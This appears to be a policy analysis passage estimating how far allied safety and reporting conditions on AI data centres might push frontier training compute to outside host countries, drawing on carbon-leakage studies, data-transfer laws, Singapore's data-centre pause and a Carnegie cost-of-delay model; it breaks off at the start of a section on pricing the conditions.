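# Would allied conditions on AI data centres push frontier training compute to other host countries?

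## What would leak, from which countries, and to where?

Developers train the most capable AI models in data centres that draw hundreds of megawatts of power, and the country where a data centre is located, the host state, can regulate what happens inside it. If a group of allied governments allowed large training sites only on safety, security and reporting terms, some developers might build in a country that asks for less. Economists call a similar effect in climate policy "leakage", where a carbon price in one country can push factories into another. For AI, leakage means computing capacity that a member of the group would have hosted but that goes to an outside country because of the conditions. No group of governments is known to apply such conditions today, so any estimate of leakage has to start from where the chips are now, how fast countries build, and how companies have reacted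 to other rules.

An American developer might be choosing between Britain and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) for a new 200-megawatt (MW) training site. In this example, Britain belongs to the group and the UAE does not. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that a major project's time to power, from approval to its first running chips, is about 34 months in Britain and about 22 months in the UAE. Both figures are rough medians, and the UAE figure leaves out any delay from the recent war between the United States and Iran. Still, the developer would expect to wait about a year longer in Britain, even if the British government set no conditions.

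Siting conditions are duties that come with permission to build or run a data centre. Under the conditions considered here, the operator would have to tell the government how many advanced chips the site holds and give notice of any training run above a certain size. Inspectors could enter the halls and check the machines and logs against those reports. The site would have to meet a physical and cyber security standard that makes it hard for a thief or a foreign intelligence service to steal a trained model. Before a large run began, an evaluator would test the developer's latest model for dangerous abilities, and the government could order a run to halt. For the developer, reporting takes some staff time and security takes money, while an evaluation or a halt can take weeks or months. In the Carnegie model, a lost year costs a 100 MW American site more than $500 million.

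If the developer then builds in the UAE, that counts as leakage only if it would have built in Britain without the conditions. The developer may have chosen the UAE anyway because of the year's head start. Or it may have preferred Britain, perhaps for its engineers or its distance from a war in which the Iranian military has threatened AI sites in the Gulf, until the conditions changed its decision. An observer who sees only the finished building in Abu Dhabi cannot tell which of these happened, and that is the main difficulty in measuring leakage.

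Governments would attach rules to data centres, despite the risk that training moves abroad, because rules are easier to enforce at home. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) points out that a state may write laws covering servers abroad, but will find them hard to enforce there, and other states may contest them. On its own territory, it can check compliance at the point where a developer's data and code arrive at the data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a company is easier to inspect and bargain with once it has sunk capital in a country, which implies that a developer can most easily go elsewhere before it starts building.

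### How to measure it

The leakage rate compares what outside hosts gain with what members lose:

**leakage rate = capacity gained by outside hosts because of the conditions ÷ capacity lost by members because of the conditions**

Suppose the conditions reduce the members' capacity by 1,000 MW. Developers build 300 MW of that in outside hosts and never build the other 700 MW. The leakage rate is 300 ÷ 1,000, or 30%. The rate would be zero if none of the lost capacity moved elsewhere and 100% if all of it did. It could in principle exceed 100% if a rival abroad took advantage of the members' reduced capacity to build more than they had lost.

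Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's data centre in Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on just over 200 MW by December 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That is roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, or 500 chips per megawatt. At that rate, the 300 MW in the example would power about 150,000 chips, one and a half times as many as Abilene had then. The full 1,000 MW, which is the entire output of a typical nuclear power plant, would power about 500,000. The Carnegie team describe a 100 MW site as large but no longer big enough for frontier training. Converting megawatts to chips this way gives only an order of magnitude, because each GB200 is a module with two graphics processors, so counts of modules and processors differ by a factor of two, and later generations of chips draw different amounts of power.

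Both the numerator and the denominator compare a world with the conditions to a world without them, rather than one year to another. If the members host 5,000 MW today, would have reached 9,000 MW by 2030 without conditions, and reach 8,000 MW with them, they have lost 1,000 MW even though their capacity grew by more than half. Similarly, a new campus in the Gulf adds nothing to the numerator if its backers would have built it anyway. Several Gulf states are already courting developers with energy and capital, so much of what is built there will not count.

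What happens to the 700 MW depends on which input is scarce. If chips are scarce, another buyer will soon take the ones a developer does not install in Britain. Those chips raise the leakage rate if they go to an outside host, and reduce the members' loss if they go to another operator inside the coalition. If power and grid connections are scarce in the outside hosts, the displaced project cannot be built there for years and the leakage rate stays low.

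The leakage rate also doesn't measure how much capacity moves. Suppose one coalition loses 100 MW at a leakage rate of 90%, and another loses 5,000 MW at a rate of 20%. The first leaks 90 MW, less than half of Abilene, while the second leaks 1,000 MW, enough for several frontier sites. A government that worries about training runs it can't observe should care more about the second case, even though its leakage rate is much lower.

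### Three routes out

The simplest way for training compute to leak is for a developer to build its next site in an outside host instead of a member state. This is slow, since even the UAE needs close to two years per project, and it is visible, since nobody can hide a construction site of several hundred megawatts. Existing sites are harder to move, but operators replace their chips and servers, which make up about 80% of a data centre's capital cost, every three to six years. At each replacement, an operator could put the new chips in another country, though it would leave behind a working power connection, which takes longest to get.

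Workloads can move between countries without anyone building a new data centre. A developer with 200 MW in Britain and 200 MW in Texas might train its models in Britain and use the Texas site for inference (running finished models to answer users' requests). If Britain then put conditions on large training runs and Texas did not, the developer could swap the two jobs. Each country would have as many chips as before, so a census of data centres would show no leakage, even though 200 MW of frontier training had left the coalition. The formula therefore has to count capacity used for frontier training, wherever anyone can measure that, and not just floor space and megawatts. Swapping would gain the developer little if the conditions applied to every large site, whatever its use, rather than specifically to training runs.

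Moving workloads abroad is a realistic option only where very large clusters already exist. Customers of the public cloud, who rent computing power from companies such as Amazon or Microsoft, can choose the region in which their job will run. But the experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed in 2023 and 2024 warned that many regions have few chips of a given type, sometimes too few to train a large model in reasonable time.

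The third route is the growth of rivals. Conditions make the members' developers a little slower or more expensive, so a competitor with its sites in an outside host wins some of their customers, earns more and buys more chips. Capacity then shifts from members to outside hosts even though no developer has relocated. This route is the hardest of the three to detect, because the rival would have grown to some extent anyway. It may also matter most for safety, because a developer that moves one site abroad still has staff, offices and a reputation in a member state, while a foreign rival may have none of these there.

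All three routes are legal and can be entirely open. In export control, by contrast, "leakage" usually means that chips or know-how reach someone who should not have them. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* uses the word for the unauthorised transfer of sensitive knowledge, and governments that talk of stopping leakage have theft and smuggling in mind. Customs checks and chip tracking work against smuggling, but they do not stop a company with a US export licence from comparing two countries' rules and building in the one it prefers.

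### A coalition with or without the United States

The answer depends more on which countries belong to the coalition than on any detail of the conditions, because the world's AI chips are so unevenly spread. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that in 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI compute, China had 14% and the European Union had less than 5%. That leaves about 11% for all countries other than the United States and China, including those in the EU. All the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to have less computing power than the single cluster Amazon built for the developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large AI cluster in operation. These estimates are based on public information and are more than a year old in a fast-moving industry, but no plausible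 correction would change the ranking.

A narrow coalition would consist of allied middle powers such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and European states, without the United States. Its members would host well under 11% of the world's advanced AI compute, since that figure also includes the Gulf, India and Malaysia. The largest host outside the coalition would be the United States. For a developer put off by British conditions, Texas would have clear advantages over Abu Dhabi. Projects there take about 24 months on average, hardly longer than in the UAE. Most leading developers are American and already run large sites at home, so they could move workloads to those sites as well as build new ones, and chips for US sites need no export licence. Leakage from a narrow coalition would therefore probably go mainly to the United States, and its effect on safety would depend on American rules.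 Because the coalition's members host little frontier training now, much of the effect would fall on sites they hope to attract.

The Carnegie paper argues that a bloc with even a single-digit share of global compute supply could do real harm to others if it could credibly take that share offline, and compares the bloc's position to OPEC's in oil. The argument holds only as long as users cannot quickly replace the missing capacity elsewhere, which is what leakage would let them do. A narrow coalition without the United States, which has three-quarters of the world's compute, is badly placed to prevent this.

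If the United States joined, the coalition would host at least three-quarters of advanced AI compute and at most about 86%, which is everything outside China. American developers would be unlikely to move training to China, because the US controls exports of advanced chips to it. The remaining countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and India, together host about a tenth of advanced compute and have few large clusters to which a developer could immediately move a frontier run. Leakage would therefore have to come mostly from new construction and the growth of rivals, over years. But far more training could leak than from a coalition without the United States, because the conditions would apply to nearly all frontier training outside China.

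Present capacity is a poor guide to where the next site could go. The outside hosts started from very little. In October 2023 Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the regions in which six big cloud companies offered graphics processors suited to AI. Eight regions in the United States and one in the Netherlands offered the H100, then Nvidia's best chip for training, and no others did. Saudi Arabia and Malaysia each had one region with a chip from 2017, and India had three regions, none with an H100. The UAE had three cloud regions with no such processors. The count left out private clusters and Google's own chips, and it recorded the types of chip on offer, not their numbers. Yet less than three years later, the Carnegie team ranked the UAE first among ten countries as a place to build.

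### The nearest existing grouping

The closest thing to an international coalition on AI infrastructure is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and data centres and to reduce dependence on China. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. On 15 November 2026 ten participants signed a further declaration, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain.

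Two likely destinations for leaking capacity, the UAE and India, are thus inside this club. But its declaration, which Tulsa Today printed in full, sets out a common understanding of the need to protect sensitive technology that hostile actors might steal or acquire, and critical infrastructure, such as ports, communications networks and energy systems, that they might disrupt or control. It is concerned with outsiders who attack the supply chain, whereas siting conditions deal with what the operator itself does in the data centre. The declaration does not oblige anyone to report a training run, admit an inspector or test a model.

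But a companion statement, signed by 35 countries in June 2026, commits them to champion a "pro-growth regulatory environment" (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*). A government could reconcile that commitment with light reporting duties more easily than with a power to halt a training run.

The San Francisco signatories also proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience and one on "pro-innovation" policy. Participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) from WAM, the UAE's state news agency. The security group could conceivably produce a shared standard for the physical and cyber security of data centres, though no signatory has announced one. Some of the technical groundwork for reporting may come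 from the Gulf. According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), the Abu Dhabi company G42 proposed in February 2026 to give partners continuous, verifiable information on where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 designed this to reassure the United States about its chips, and so far it is only one company's proposal, but it suggests that an outside host could still have some checks.

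Europe's position is unsettled. The European Commission and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026, as CNA's *EU joins US-led 'Pax Silica' on securing AI, chip supply chains* reported, and Germany and Sweden are also members. But none of the four was among the ten who signed in San Francisco. The Turkish broadcaster A News, citing the Financial Times, reported that the American official in charge expected all four to sign the following week. It is unclear whether they did. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still counted ten signatories on 3 December, but an article on a minor news site is weak evidence. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, describes a fear among some EU governments that Washington's broad rules could limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology. European states would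 need that freedom to join a narrow coalition.

Pax Silica is a loose body. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the initiative but lists the usual complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Saudi Arabia and Malaysia did not sign the San Francisco Declaration and do not belong to Pax Silica. Malaysia has joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a rival body that China launched in July 2026 and that had 37 members by November, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an opinion piece from Hong Kong. A country can belong to both bodies, as Kazakhstan does.

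If Pax Silica's members ever adopted siting conditions, the UAE and India would be covered from the start, and a developer trying to avoid the conditions would turn first to countries such as Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. A narrow coalition built around Canada, Britain, Japan and the European states would not initially include the UAE, India, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia or the United States.

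## What happened when comparable rules were tightened in some places but not others?

No siting conditions are in force, so nobody can measure leakage from them directly. But governments have often tightened other rules when their neighbours did not. European countries put a price on carbon emissions, dozens of countries restricted the export of personal data, Singapore stopped approving new data centres, China banned bitcoin mining, and American voters backed limits on data centres near their homes. Economists have studied the European carbon price far more closely than the other cases.

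### What economists expected from carbon prices

Since 2005, the EU Emissions Trading System has required power companies and heavy industry to hand in one permit, called an allowance, for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Companies can trade allowances, which gives emissions a price that a steelmaker in Germany faces but a competitor in Turkey does not. As with computing capacity, the leakage rate for carbon is the rise in emissions outside the scheme divided by the fall inside it.

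Most forecasts of carbon leakage rates come from models of the world economy. Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, collected 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. Where the modellers assumed no charge on imports, typical estimates were between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14%. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in a later review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, found a mean almost twice as high, 27% across 25 modelling studies, with single estimates from −8% to 90%. (A negative rate means that emissions also fell outside the scheme, perhaps because cleaner technology spread.) The two reviews also differ on whether models of the whole economy give higher or lower leakage than models of a single industry. Neither average is precise enough to apply to AI.

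In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, larger coalitions have lower leakage rates. The rate falls by nearly five percentage points for each additional tenth of global emissions covered. Paroussos and co-authors, whose work they cite, estimated that if China joined Europe's climate effort, leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28% to 3%, because China is a huge market and has much of the world's energy-intensive industry. The United States has a similar weight in AI, with about three-quarters of advanced compute, so its membership would probably reduce the leakage rate a great deal, though not necessarily the number of megawatts that leak.

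### What happened to trade and production

Once the European system had run for some years, researchers could check the forecasts. Naegele and Zaklan (2017), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, combined trade data with official records from the system. If carbon costs were driving production out of Europe, the most heavily affected industries should have imported more, or exported less, relative to the others. They found no evidence of leakage using four measures of policy strictness, either in total trade or in trade between pairs of countries. Chen and colleagues pooled 13 estimates from three trade studies and also could not distinguish the effect from zero.

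A multinational company might respond by running its European plants less and its foreign plants more, without any visible change in an industry's trade. An AI developer with sites in both Britain and Texas could do something similar. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, looked for such shifts in 1,122 multinationals between 2007 and 2014 and found no significant leakage. China first tried carbon trading in regional pilot schemes, where the average carbon price was only about $5 a tonne. Two of the research teams in Chen and colleagues' review, however, found that firms regulated under these schemes moved emissions to sister companies outside them.

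Electricity generation shifts to unregulated areas more easily than steel production does. California and a group of north-eastern US states each put a carbon price on their power stations while neighbouring states did not. A Californian utility could then import electricity from existing plants next door over existing lines, with no difference to customers. Caron, Rausch and Winchester modelled the Californian scheme and estimated a leakage rate of 45%. Chen and colleagues' pooled estimate, based on actual power generation, suggests that generation rose outside the regulated areas, but its uncertainty range just includes zero. They also note that the north-eastern scheme led utilities to import more power from gas-fired plants in nearby states.

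A training run is more like electricity than steel in this respect, because the finished model is the same wherever the chips are. But the comparison is limited because power stations often have spare capacity, whereas a developer whose chips in Texas are all busy would have to set other work aside to make room for the run, or send that work to Britain in exchange.

### Why so little industry moved

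The forecasts and the outcome probably differed mainly because the EU paid industry to stay. Most of the trade studies cover the system's first three phases, up to 2020, when vulnerable industries received generous free allowances. Suppose a cement works emits a million tonnes a year, the price is €20 a tonne and the government gives it 900,000 allowances. The works has to buy only 100,000, so its bill is €2 million instead of €20 million. It still gains by cutting emissions, because it can sell any allowances it saves. But if it moves to Turkey, it loses the free allowances, which are worth €18 million a year.

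Modellers, by contrast, often assume that firms pay the full carbon price. The most exposed firms in Europe largely did not pay it, so the absence of trade leakage there does not show how they would respond if they did. The EU still considers the protection necessary. According to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, exposed sectors will keep receiving free allowances from 2026 to 2030, although Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, expects a new charge on imports to replace them gradually. An AI developer under siting conditions would have no comparable protection unless the host government chose to compensate it for the costs of security and delays.

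Chen and colleagues report other explanations. Governments issued too many allowances, energy was a fairly small part of most firms' costs, and some firms could pass the carbon price on to their customers. Recessions and swings in demand affected trade more than the carbon price did, which makes any small effect of the price hard to detect.

Some of the gap comes from what each method can measure. Someone who studies firms or trade flows cannot observe the whole world economy. If Europe burns less coal, for example, coal gets cheaper and other countries burn more of it, even though no factory has moved. Models can include this effect, and something similar would happen in AI if chips that one country's developers don't buy went to a buyer elsewhere. But many models assume that capital stays in its own country, so they leave out firms that keep their old plant and build the next one abroad.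 Researchers have since found the clearest signs of movement in this kind of new investment.

### Where firms built next

Chen and colleagues pooled 25 estimates from four studies of investment and found significant leakage. Some of the studies measure investment by value and others by the number of foreign subsidiaries, so the pooled figure indicates the direction of the effect but not the share of capacity that moved. Firms under the Chinese pilots were already investing elsewhere about three years after the schemes began.

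The European results are weaker and depend on the type of firm. Koch and Basse Mama (2019), in *Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage?*, compared German multinationals covered by the system with similar firms that were not. On average, the carbon price had almost no effect on covered firms' investment abroad, though the estimate is imprecise. But firms that could easily relocate raised their investment outside the EU by 52%, plus or minus 47 percentage points. Covered firms also had 28% more affiliates outside the EU than they would otherwise have had, plus or minus 24 points, and Koch and Basse Mama suggest that these firms may have been preparing for later moves. Both ranges only just exclude zero, so the size of either effect is very uncertain.

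The firms that moved investment were not the big polluters. Koch told Clean Energy Wire, in *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade*, that the effect was particularly small in energy-intensive sectors because their capital costs are usually high, which makes relocation expensive. Few buildings cost more than a frontier data centre, but most of that money goes into servers, which the operator replaces every few years and can install somewhere else. Much of the capacity that developers will use in 2030 has also not been built yet, and a company can build its next site in another country without abandoning an existing one. A developer can therefore probably move its investment about as easily as Koch's mobile firms until it builds a site, after which its position is closer to a steelmaker's.

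Other studies of investment differ on how large the effect is. In *Outward Foreign Direct Investment Patterns of Italian Firms*, Borghesi, Franco and Marin (2020) followed about 22,000 manufacturers and found that the carbon price only weakly affected how many new subsidiaries they opened outside the system. In *Environmental policy and investment location*, D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2025) estimated how a country's carbon price changes the probability that a firm will put productive capacity there. Chen and colleagues reviewed an earlier version of that paper and describe the overall leakage as small but more evident in polluting industries.

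*Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries* (Känzig, Marenz and Olbert, 2024) matched the locations of multinationals' African subsidiaries with local emissions data and found that emissions there rose when the parent company faced higher carbon prices in Europe. The parents also invested less in Europe, while their worldwide investment did not change. If that is right, roughly all the investment Europe lost went elsewhere, which would be a leakage rate near 100% for those firms, measured in money. The working paper covers one group of companies, but its more worrying result shows why a reassuring average for trade does not settle the question.

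### Laws that pull data centres in

Data-protection law has affected data centres directly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets conditions on sending personal data abroad, and many other countries have adopted similar rules. A company that finds those conditions too burdensome can process the data at home instead, which may require a new data centre.

In *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) tested whether restricting data transfers affects where data centres are built. They graded national laws from 0 (no restriction) to 6 (a regulator must approve every transfer) and counted new data centres in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. By the end of that period, 71 countries had adopted a law at least as strict as the GDPR, which they graded 4. Because countries tightened their rules in different years, they could compare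 each one with countries that had not yet done so, or never did.

On average, a country that tightened its law gained about 0.7 extra data centres a year, or 21% more than before. The standard error is larger than the estimate, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative. The result is clearer for countries whose industries sell mostly to consumers and therefore handle a lot of personal data. They gained about 1.3 extra data centres a year, or 33%. After Kässi and Lehdonvirta correct for the number of subgroups they tested, this result is statistically significant only if they also limit the influence of a few extreme values.

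Kässi and Lehdonvirta also checked whether the new data centres had been diverted from neighbouring countries. If a German law had drawn investment away from Ireland, for example, data centre openings in the rest of the region should have fallen after the law changed, but they did not. The test covers only countries in the same region and would not detect a move from Europe to America or the Gulf. They consider such moves unlikely because cloud services need to be close to their users. That reasoning is much weaker for training, because no user is waiting for an answer.

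The main difficulty is that these laws work in the opposite direction from siting conditions. A data-transfer law makes it harder to use computers abroad, while a siting condition makes it more expensive to use them at home. Kässi and Lehdonvirta's own model makes the difference clear. A firm can use local or foreign computing, foreign computing is cheaper, and the law requires a minimum share to be local. The average price per unit is then:

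**average price = foreign price + (local price − foreign price) × required local share**

If foreign computing costs $1.00 an hour, local computing costs $1.20 and the law requires half to be local, the firm pays $1.10 on average. If its response to price is moderately strong (0.5 on the model's parameter), a firm that used 100 units abroad would now use about 83, of which 41 would be at home. The country would gain data centres even though the firm's total computing would fall by 17%.

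Siting conditions would raise the local price of computing without requiring firms to do any share of it locally. Suppose that computing costs $1.00 at home and $1.10 abroad. In this model, conditions that add 5% would move no computing abroad, because home would still be cheaper, but conditions that add 15% would move all of it. Real firms differ from each other and have other reasons to prefer one country, so the change would be more gradual. But conditions could still cause almost no leakage up to some level of cost and a great deal beyond it, in which case evidence from mild rules would be a poor guide to the effects of strict ones.

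The GDPR also reduced demand for computing among the firms it affected, according to a 2024 study by Demirer and co-authors cited by Kässi and Lehdonvirta. The equivalent for AI would be developers cancelling or scaling down training instead of moving it, which would lower the leakage rate without making the members any better off.

### Limits on building data centres

Singapore offers a more direct comparison. It paused approvals for new data centres in 2019 and resumed a limited number in 2022. Over the same period, a cluster of data centres grew just across the strait in Johor, southern Malaysia. The newsletter Power Shift Chronicles puts Johor's capacity at about 5.8 gigawatts (GW) by mid-2025 and names Singapore's restrictions as the main cause. But that figure includes data centres that were under construction or only committed, as well as those in operation, and the newsletter does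 not estimate what Johor would have built without the restrictions.

The timing suggests that the pause explains the start of the cluster better than its size. Johor's capacity roughly doubled in the year to mid-2025, so nearly 3 GW of the total appeared more than five years after the pause began, when demand for AI was rising almost everywhere. Singapore also has too little spare land and power to have hosted Johor's 5.8 GW itself. If, for example, Singapore would have approved another 1,000 MW without the pause, and developers built 800 MW of that in Johor instead, the leakage rate would be 80%, but leakage would account for only about 14% of Johor's capacity.

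Even so, a high leakage rate is plausible here. Johor is near enough to serve many of Singapore's customers, and a developer without a permit could not stay in Singapore by spending more on security or paperwork, as it could under siting conditions. Johor's later history also suggests that an outside host may not remain permissive. According to Power Shift Chronicles, the Malaysian government has since announced its own pause on data centres that are not for AI, because of water and power shortages.

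Ireland's regulator stopped new grid connections for data centres around Dublin in 2021 and reopened them in December 2025 with conditions. Operators must install enough generation or batteries on site to cover their full demand, and must move to 80% renewable power over six years. These conditions concern electricity, not safety, but they test whether companies will accept expensive requirements to build in a particular country. It is too early to know whether they will.

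In the United States, the pressure for tighter rules comes from voters. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026), citing the election website Ballotpedia, reported that voters had favoured limits in 53 of the 54 local ballot measures on data centres decided by 20 November. Some of these votes blocked a proposed project, while others supported restrictions or only registered opposition. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, had already ended automatic approval for new ones in March 2025.

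A developer that loses a vote in one county can try another county or state and keep the same currency, federal law and access to chips. Local limits therefore probably move projects within the country far more than out of it. Power Shift Chronicles argues that large cloud companies are also hedging against local opposition by building in the Gulf, Quebec and the Nordic countries, but it does not trace any blocked American project to a foreign site. It attributes a slowdown in new US capacity in late 2025 to shortages of power and grid connections, which would push companies abroad whether or not voters objected.

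The votes are also too recent to have had a visible effect on foreign construction. If the Carnegie team's estimate of 22 months is right, a developer that turned to the UAE in November 2026 would have its first chips running around September 2028. Announcements may come sooner, but companies often announce sites they never build. A list of blocked projects that records where each developer built instead, if anywhere, would be more useful evidence.

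### The bitcoin miners

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining shows how quickly computing can leave a country when it is easy to move. Miners earn new coins by running specialised machines that repeatedly try possible answers to a mathematical puzzle. Each machine is about the size of a shoebox and works on its own, with little more than electricity, cooling and an ordinary internet connection. After the ban, many operators shipped their machines to countries such as Kazakhstan and the United States and resumed mining there, while others continued secretly in China.

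Kässi and Lehdonvirta note that miners choose their sites mainly for cheap energy and cooling. They use mining centres to check their main result, because data-transfer laws should not affect an industry that handles no personal data, and they find no effect.

The chips in a frontier cluster can also be moved, but they exchange data constantly during training, so the operator needs tens of thousands of them in one place, with a fast network and enough cooling. If OpenAI removed the chips from Abilene, it would need another site with about 200 MW of power ready, and few such sites are empty anywhere. The miners also had no legal way to stay, whereas a developer could stay by complying with the siting conditions. The Chinese case is therefore best read as an upper limit on how fast frontier training could move. Training would move far more slowly unless the developer already had a large cluster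 abroad. A developer also could not keep operating in secret, as some miners did, because it is hard to hide 200 MW of demand from the grid operator.

### Which cases are most like frontier training

Johor is the closest match because it involves data centres themselves, which were built there after neighbouring Singapore made it harder to build at home. It is also among the least well measured cases, since nobody has established how much Singapore would otherwise have hosted. Singapore's complete stop on new data centres was also harsher than any condition that an operator can meet.

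The studies of investment under carbon prices rank second. They cover factories rather than data centres, but the firms faced the same choice as an AI developer between accepting a cost at home and building the next plant elsewhere. The studies also had comparison groups, which makes them the most informative evidence for a wide coalition, whose developers would need new sites to leave. They suggest that some investment would move, but do not show how much.

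For a narrow coalition, the American electricity case may be the better guide, even though it ranks third overall. Developers could send training to existing clusters in the United States without waiting two years for a new building, much as Californian utilities bought power from neighbouring states. The 45% leakage in the Californian model is not an estimate for AI, but it shows that leakage can be substantial when a neighbouring jurisdiction already has the capacity.

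The American ballot measures rank fourth because, although they concern data centres, most of the movement they cause will probably be between states. Bitcoin mining ranks fifth. It is computing that moved for legal reasons, but its equipment is far easier to relocate than an AI data centre's. The data-transfer laws rank last because they reward companies for staying, even though the evidence on them includes the best data on data centres.

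## How costly would conditions have to be to move a training site?

Developers will accept some extra cost to build in the country they prefer, so a condition moves a training site only if it costs more than that preference is worth. Estimating leakage therefore requires knowing how much a data centre is worth in different countries and how much of that value a condition would take away. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model that covers most of the first question. They studied how democracies could attract data centres, and did not examine safety rules. But their model estimates the cost of delay, which is probably the largest cost a safety rule can impose.

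### How the model values a data centre

The model covers twelve years of a hypothetical 100 MW data centre in each of ten countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE and the United States. The owner is a hyperscaler, a giant cloud company such as Google or Amazon. It builds on empty land, pays for the project out of its own profits and uses Nvidia's GB200 chips.

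Computing equipment takes about 70% of the capital budget and costs much the same everywhere. The other 30% pays for the building, electrical systems and cooling, and the researchers adjusted these costs for each country using a construction cost index.

The owner then waits for power. The model averages the wait in two cases, one where the site runs on its own gas turbines until the grid connection arrives and one where it stays idle until then. For the United States, the waits are 18 and 30 months, which average 24. After the first chips switch on, the site takes another year to reach its full 100 MW.

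Once the site is running, its owner earns $10 for every hour that a GB200 is in use. At Abilene's ratio of 500 chips per megawatt, the site would hold about 50,000 chips. If they are in use 70% of the time, they earn about $256 million a month. Allowing for cooling power and servers without AI chips lowers this to about $200 million, close to the paper's own figure. Rents fall as newer chips appear, and the owner replaces its chips every four years. A developer that trains its own AI models on the site collects no rent, but the economic model counts the rent that someone else would have paid as the developer's income.

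The model subtracts electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes from this revenue. It then discounts future earnings by 6% a year, a large technology company's approximate cost of capital after inflation, so a dollar earned next year counts as about 94 cents today. Finally, it values the business after year twelve at eight times its average yearly operating profit before tax and depreciation, discounts that value too, and adds it to the rest. The total, called the life cycle value, is roughly $10 billion for the American site.

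### What a delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues changed one input at a time and recorded how much value the American site lost.

| Change | Loss of life cycle value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| 12-month delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| 6-month delay | $353 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 3-month delay | $178 million |
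| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Electricity price rises by a quarter | $110 million |

A year's delay costs about $550 million by the paper's estimate, which is more than doubling the electricity price would cost. The electricity price has a smaller effect because electricity bills equal less than 5% of the site's revenue in the model's main case.

In the model, a one-year delay postpones the owner's revenue of $200 million a month but doesn't eliminate it, and the owner also buys the chips later. The delay therefore costs much less than the $2.4 billion of revenue earned in a year. If a $10 billion project slips by one year at a 6% discount rate, it is worth $10 billion ÷ 1.06, or $9.43 billion. That loss of about $570 million is very close to the model's result, so most of the cost of delay in the model seems to be the ordinary cost of waiting for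 money.

For a company that pays 12% for its capital, the same delay would cut the project's value by almost 11%. A frontier developer may lose even more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that opening a site early helps its owner train better models, win customers and build the next generation sooner, and that for the largest sites a few months could be worth billions of dollars. They do not derive that figure from the model, but it is a good reason to treat $550 million as a low estimate for a company in a close race.

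The monthly cost of delay in the table ranges from $45 million to $59 million. Part of this variation is an artefact of the model, which adds up cash flows by whole years, so its results jump when a delay pushes a large chip purchase from one year into the next. That is why a one-year delay costs less than twice as much as a six-month delay.

### How the countries compare

Only the UAE, at 22 months, has a shorter time to power than the United States. Most of the other countries need two to three years, but South Korea takes 40 months and Germany 42. The ranking by life cycle value follows these times closely, with the UAE first, the United States second, India fifth and Germany last.

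A site in the UAE is worth about $350 million (3.5%) more than the same site in the United States. The two-month head start would account for only about a third of that at American rates, and the rest must come from other inputs, such as taxes and construction costs.

An American site that opens a year late loses about 5.5% of its value and falls to fifth place, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Finland, Canada and India must therefore be less than 5.5% behind an American site that opens on time, and Britain, France, Australia, South Korea and Germany must be further behind. Britain's deficit is probably much larger than 5.5%. British sites open ten months later than American ones, which would cost roughly $500 million if delay costs as much per month as it does in America. Industrial electricity in Britain is about three times as expensive, which would add another $880 million.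 The total is about $1.4 billion, before any difference in taxes or construction costs.

The estimate that ranks the UAE first leaves out the US-Iranian war, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues also modelled two war scenarios. In a short war, construction takes six months longer, the building and its power systems cost 10% more, and war insurance costs 0.5% of capital spending a year. The UAE site is then worth 1.7% less than the American one. In a prolonged war, construction takes a year longer, the building and power systems cost 20% more, and insurance costs 1% a year, which makes the UAE site worth 7.8% less than the American one and puts it in sixth place. On American figures, the delay accounts for about half of the UAE's loss in the prolonged war, and insurance and construction costs account for the rest.

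India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign data-centre operators that serve customers around the world. It could be worth more than half a billion dollars for an eligible 100 MW site, about as much as opening a year earlier. The ranking excludes the tax holiday because India had not yet put it into effect when the paper appeared in June 2026, and the terms of eligibility were unclear. Including it might move India ahead of the United States. But American companies would still owe some US tax on their global profits, so part of the benefit could go to the US Treasury.

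### A price for the conditions

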